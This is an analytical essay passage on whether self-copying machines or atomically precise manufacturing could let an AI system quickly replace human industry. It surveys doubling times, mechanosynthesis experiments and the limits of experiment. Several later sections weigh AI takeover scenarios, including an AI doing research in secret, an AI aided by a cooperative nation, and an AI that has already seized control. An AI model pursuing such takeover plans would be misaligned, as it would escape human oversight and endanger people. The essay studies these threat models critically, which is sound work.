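Some bacteria double in hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think they may be too simple to build complex machines. So they look at animals with brains, which can adjust their behaviour to what they sense. Fruit fly populations can double in days in ideal conditions. Rats, a more conservative comparison, take about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that "days or weeks" is a reasonable upper limit on how fast a population of robots could double.

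The table shows how long each copier would take to grow from a kilogram to a million tonnes, somewhat more than the weight of 10 million humanoid robots. It uses example doubling times of two hours for bacteria and two days for flies, and assumes unlimited food and space.

| Copier | Time to double | Time for 30 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's 1986 assembler | 17 minutes | 8 hours |
| Drexler's desktop factory | 1 hour | 30 hours |
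| Bacteria | 2 hours | 2.5 days |
| Fruit flies | 2 days | 2 months |
| Rats | 6 weeks | 3.5 years |

Limits on energy supply would slow the fastest of these. Sunlight averages very roughly 200 watts per square metre. Machines that stored a tenth of that energy, a much larger share than most crops store, could make about 100 grams of material per square metre each day, if the material had the energy content of wood. A layer of machines weighing 100 grams per square metre could therefore double in a day, but a layer weighing 10 kilograms per square metre would take 100 days. At this rate, 100 square kilometres of machines could make a million tonnes of material in 100 days. This is much slower than the growth of bacteria shown in the table, but still very fast compared with building factories.

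Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how much faster robots could multiply before they ran out of energy. They calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run about 100 trillion robots as efficient as human bodies, a billion times the number of humanoids made so far. If the cost reductions described earlier continued until there were that many robots, the doubling time could fall from a year to a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how quickly costs fell. No known process could build a robot in less than a second, so the extrapolation is a poor guide over such a large increase, and the animals are better evidence because they already exist.

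### Why a fast copier is not yet an industry

Flies and rats make only more flies and rats. Davidson and Hadshar accept that useful copiers would have to be complex enough to make the machines that make "all machines in the modern economy". They suggest that instincts might make copiers stop multiplying and start building, or that AI systems might send them instructions. Having a brain would not be enough to let a copier take such instructions. A fly's brain helps it find food, but nobody can load a new program into it as they can into a computer.

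Cells work in water at moderate temperatures, while making a silicon wafer involves melting silicon at more than 1,400 degrees Celsius. The forum essay *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that large temperature differences cannot last over very small distances, so a microscopic machine could not easily melt silicon in a tiny furnace. The essay adds that a self-copying machine made largely of a rare material would run short of it, as algae and bacteria often run short of iron.

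Self-replicating organisms could take over part of industry. Microbes already produce medicines and industrial chemicals, and cells can build structures as large and strong as trees. An AI system might grow fuel, plastics and building materials, and so need fewer chemical plants and mines. It would still need people or robots to make chips, wind transformers and replace pumps.

Alternatively, the AI system could replace silicon chips with hardware that its self-replicators could make, as Cotra imagines. The human brain shows that cells can do a great deal of computing on about 20 watts. But nobody knows how to grow a computer that could run a present-day AI model, and the system would have to test the new hardware thoroughly before relying on it to survive.

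A more versatile copier would probably be slower. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo argues that no bacterium is self-sufficient, because it depends on other organisms for what it consumes. He suggests that the simplest self-sufficient copier may be lichen, which grows slowly, and thinks this trade-off between generality and speed is probably fundamental. Rats and flies also eat food that other organisms have made. They have low closure, in the sense used earlier for the lunar factory, so their doubling times are somewhat too short to be a guide for machines that would have to start from air, rock and sunlight.

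### Twenty years of trying to place atoms

Drexler's other route, building with individual atoms, has a long record of missed forecasts. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, traces the attempt to build an assembler from diamond-like materials. Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration began in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed the technology would arrive by 2010.

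Almost everyone in the collaboration worked on theory. In one study, they simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool this small has to bond to the atoms to carry them, then break that bond without pulling them off the surface. In the simulations, a version of the tool with germanium atoms failed four times out of five, and a version with silicon failed every time. In a later simulation, the germanium tool always worked, a result titotal thought unlikely.

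Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. His group spent ten months on diamond and obtained only a few poor images of its surface, then switched to silicon, which is much easier to prepare. The calculations had not predicted the difficulty with diamond. titotal concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if anyone could build them at all.

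Experiments have since advanced further than titotal's account suggests. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. The team, at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies, includes Freitas and Merkle. They placed an isolated pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent), and success rates for three more complex steps ranged from 84 to 97 per cent. Their largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. They also extended some pairs into chains of four atoms, a small step towards building upwards from the surface.

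A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, shows how much the tool's design matters. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) first used a molecule that sometimes added carbon to bare silicon and sometimes removed a silicon atom instead. They could not reliably control which happened, so they could plan only about five steps in a row. They then replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, which, according to calculations, would hold its load more tightly. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts, and they used it to make structures by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

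This is real progress, which theory helped to produce, but it is still extremely far from an assembler. At a success rate of 93 per cent per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is less than one in a thousand (0.93¹⁰⁰). Drexler expected error rates of about one in a trillion. Even 163 successes in 163 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

The gap in speed is just as large. If placing each pair of carbon atoms took ten minutes, placing a billion atoms would take about 9,500 years, compared with Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds. Many tools working in parallel would shorten this, but someone would first have to build and control them. The experiments also took place in a vacuum, most of them at four degrees above absolute zero, with tools that chemists had made by ordinary methods.

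Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) did not count scanning microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because they cannot make large objects to order. The forum post *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research* sets a standard for a version of this technology that would greatly affect the world. The machinery would have to make its own weight in complex products within three days, for at most $1,000 a kilogram, and nothing that exists is close to doing this.

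### Whether intelligence can replace experiments

A superintelligent system might learn much more from each experiment than people do. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* that one bit of information, the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, can rule out half the remaining possibilities. In principle, about 40 such answers could identify the one working design among a trillion candidates (2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion).

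Real experiments are usually less informative. If an experiment has a 1 per cent chance of success, its result provides only about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was already expected. Getting 40 bits would take about 500 such experiments. A very capable system could choose more informative experiments, but only if it could predict results well enough to know which designs would divide the possibilities evenly.

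titotal doubts that theory can do this. The equations that govern atoms are too hard to solve exactly for large systems, so physicists use approximations, and good calculations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. An AI system can play a hundred thousand games of Go a minute because the rules are known and the game is entirely digital. In a laboratory, somebody has to order parts, prepare samples, maintain equipment and find out why the last experiment went wrong.

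A critic of takeover scenarios on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a similar argument about engineering. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from design to large-scale production, and a new American aircraft carrier took about ten. The critic adds that the number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years without an obvious acceleration in progress. One commenter replied that intelligence can partly replace experience, and that an AI system needs only one suitable technology for which this is true. The commenter expected swarms of microscopic robots between a day and five years after human-level AI. Fighters and carriers are also an imperfect comparison, since large weapons take years partly because of budgets and politics. But a day looks far too short, because preparing a sample and growing cells can take days.

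Protein design gives some support to both sides. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AI has reopened the path he proposed in 1981, which begins with designed proteins. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the shapes of single proteins, and work that once took months in a laboratory can now take minutes on a computer. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures measured over about half a century. Nobody has a comparable collection of measurements of working molecular machines, so an AI system would first have to gather much of the data. It would also have to get from soft proteins to the stiff parts Drexler wants, and titotal doubts that a flexible biological machine would hold a tool more precisely than the microscopes people already use.

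Automated laboratories could gather data faster. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that robots there had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous work. Outside chemists then argued that the laboratory's software had misidentified many of the products. Better AI would probably make fewer such mistakes, but the robots could work around the clock only because people had prepared the equipment for one kind of task.

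### What months would require

In the comments on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, one reader agreed that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories soon, but asked whether a million superintelligent systems could do it in a few years. As a wild guess, the reader gave a 50 per cent chance of some very powerful nanofactory-like technology, but only a 5 per cent chance that it would use diamond-like materials. titotal also thought that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria was very likely possible, but doubted that Earth had enough computing power and laboratories for the AI systems to develop it in a year.

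titotal and the reader disagreed most usefully about laboratory work. titotal argued that an AI system working in secret could either rely on people, which would limit its research to a human pace, or replace them, which would first require people to build an automated laboratory, probably over several years. The reader replied that people following an AI system's instructions could work faster than ordinary researchers, and that with a cooperative nation's help the laboratory might take less than a year. titotal answered that somebody in that nation might warn the rest of the world.

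The need for secrecy depends on whether the research happens before or after a takeover. titotal asks whether an AI system could use nanotechnology to defeat humanity, so the invention has to come first. An AI system that had already taken control could do the research openly, in as many laboratories as it wanted, while people still worked in power stations and fabs. Nanotechnology invented at that stage could still greatly shorten the time the system needed human workers.

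As in chip-making, the time needed would depend mainly on how many rounds of experiments had to be done in sequence. Thirty rounds of a week each would take about seven months. At three months each, 30 rounds would take seven and a half years, and 200 rounds would take 50 years. More laboratories would let the AI system test more designs in each round, but would not help when one experiment depended on the result of another. Once a good copier existed, multiplying it might take only days or weeks.

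The whole project could take only months if a versatile copier were physically possible and the AI system could predict its behaviour well enough to need few rounds. Suitable laboratories would also have to be ready at the start, and the copier would have to make either everything that data centres need or a new kind of computer. None of this is known to be impossible, but failure on any one point could add years, so the project seems very unlikely to take only months with anything like today's knowledge. It is much harder to rule out that it could be finished within a decade or two after superintelligent AI arrives, because that would leave time for many rounds and for new laboratories.

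People, or automated laboratories that people had built and stocked, would almost certainly do the first laboratory work. Most of these people would probably be scientists and technicians working openly for universities, biotechnology firms or AI companies to develop medicines or better materials. *If Anyone Builds It* also predicts that AI would begin with existing biological laboratories. It need not take many people, since the paper by Blue and colleagues has only 58 authors. But their microscopes, vacuum pumps, coolants and electricity came from ordinary industry, so an AI system that took this route would still depend on tens of millions of other workers until its copiers could do without them.
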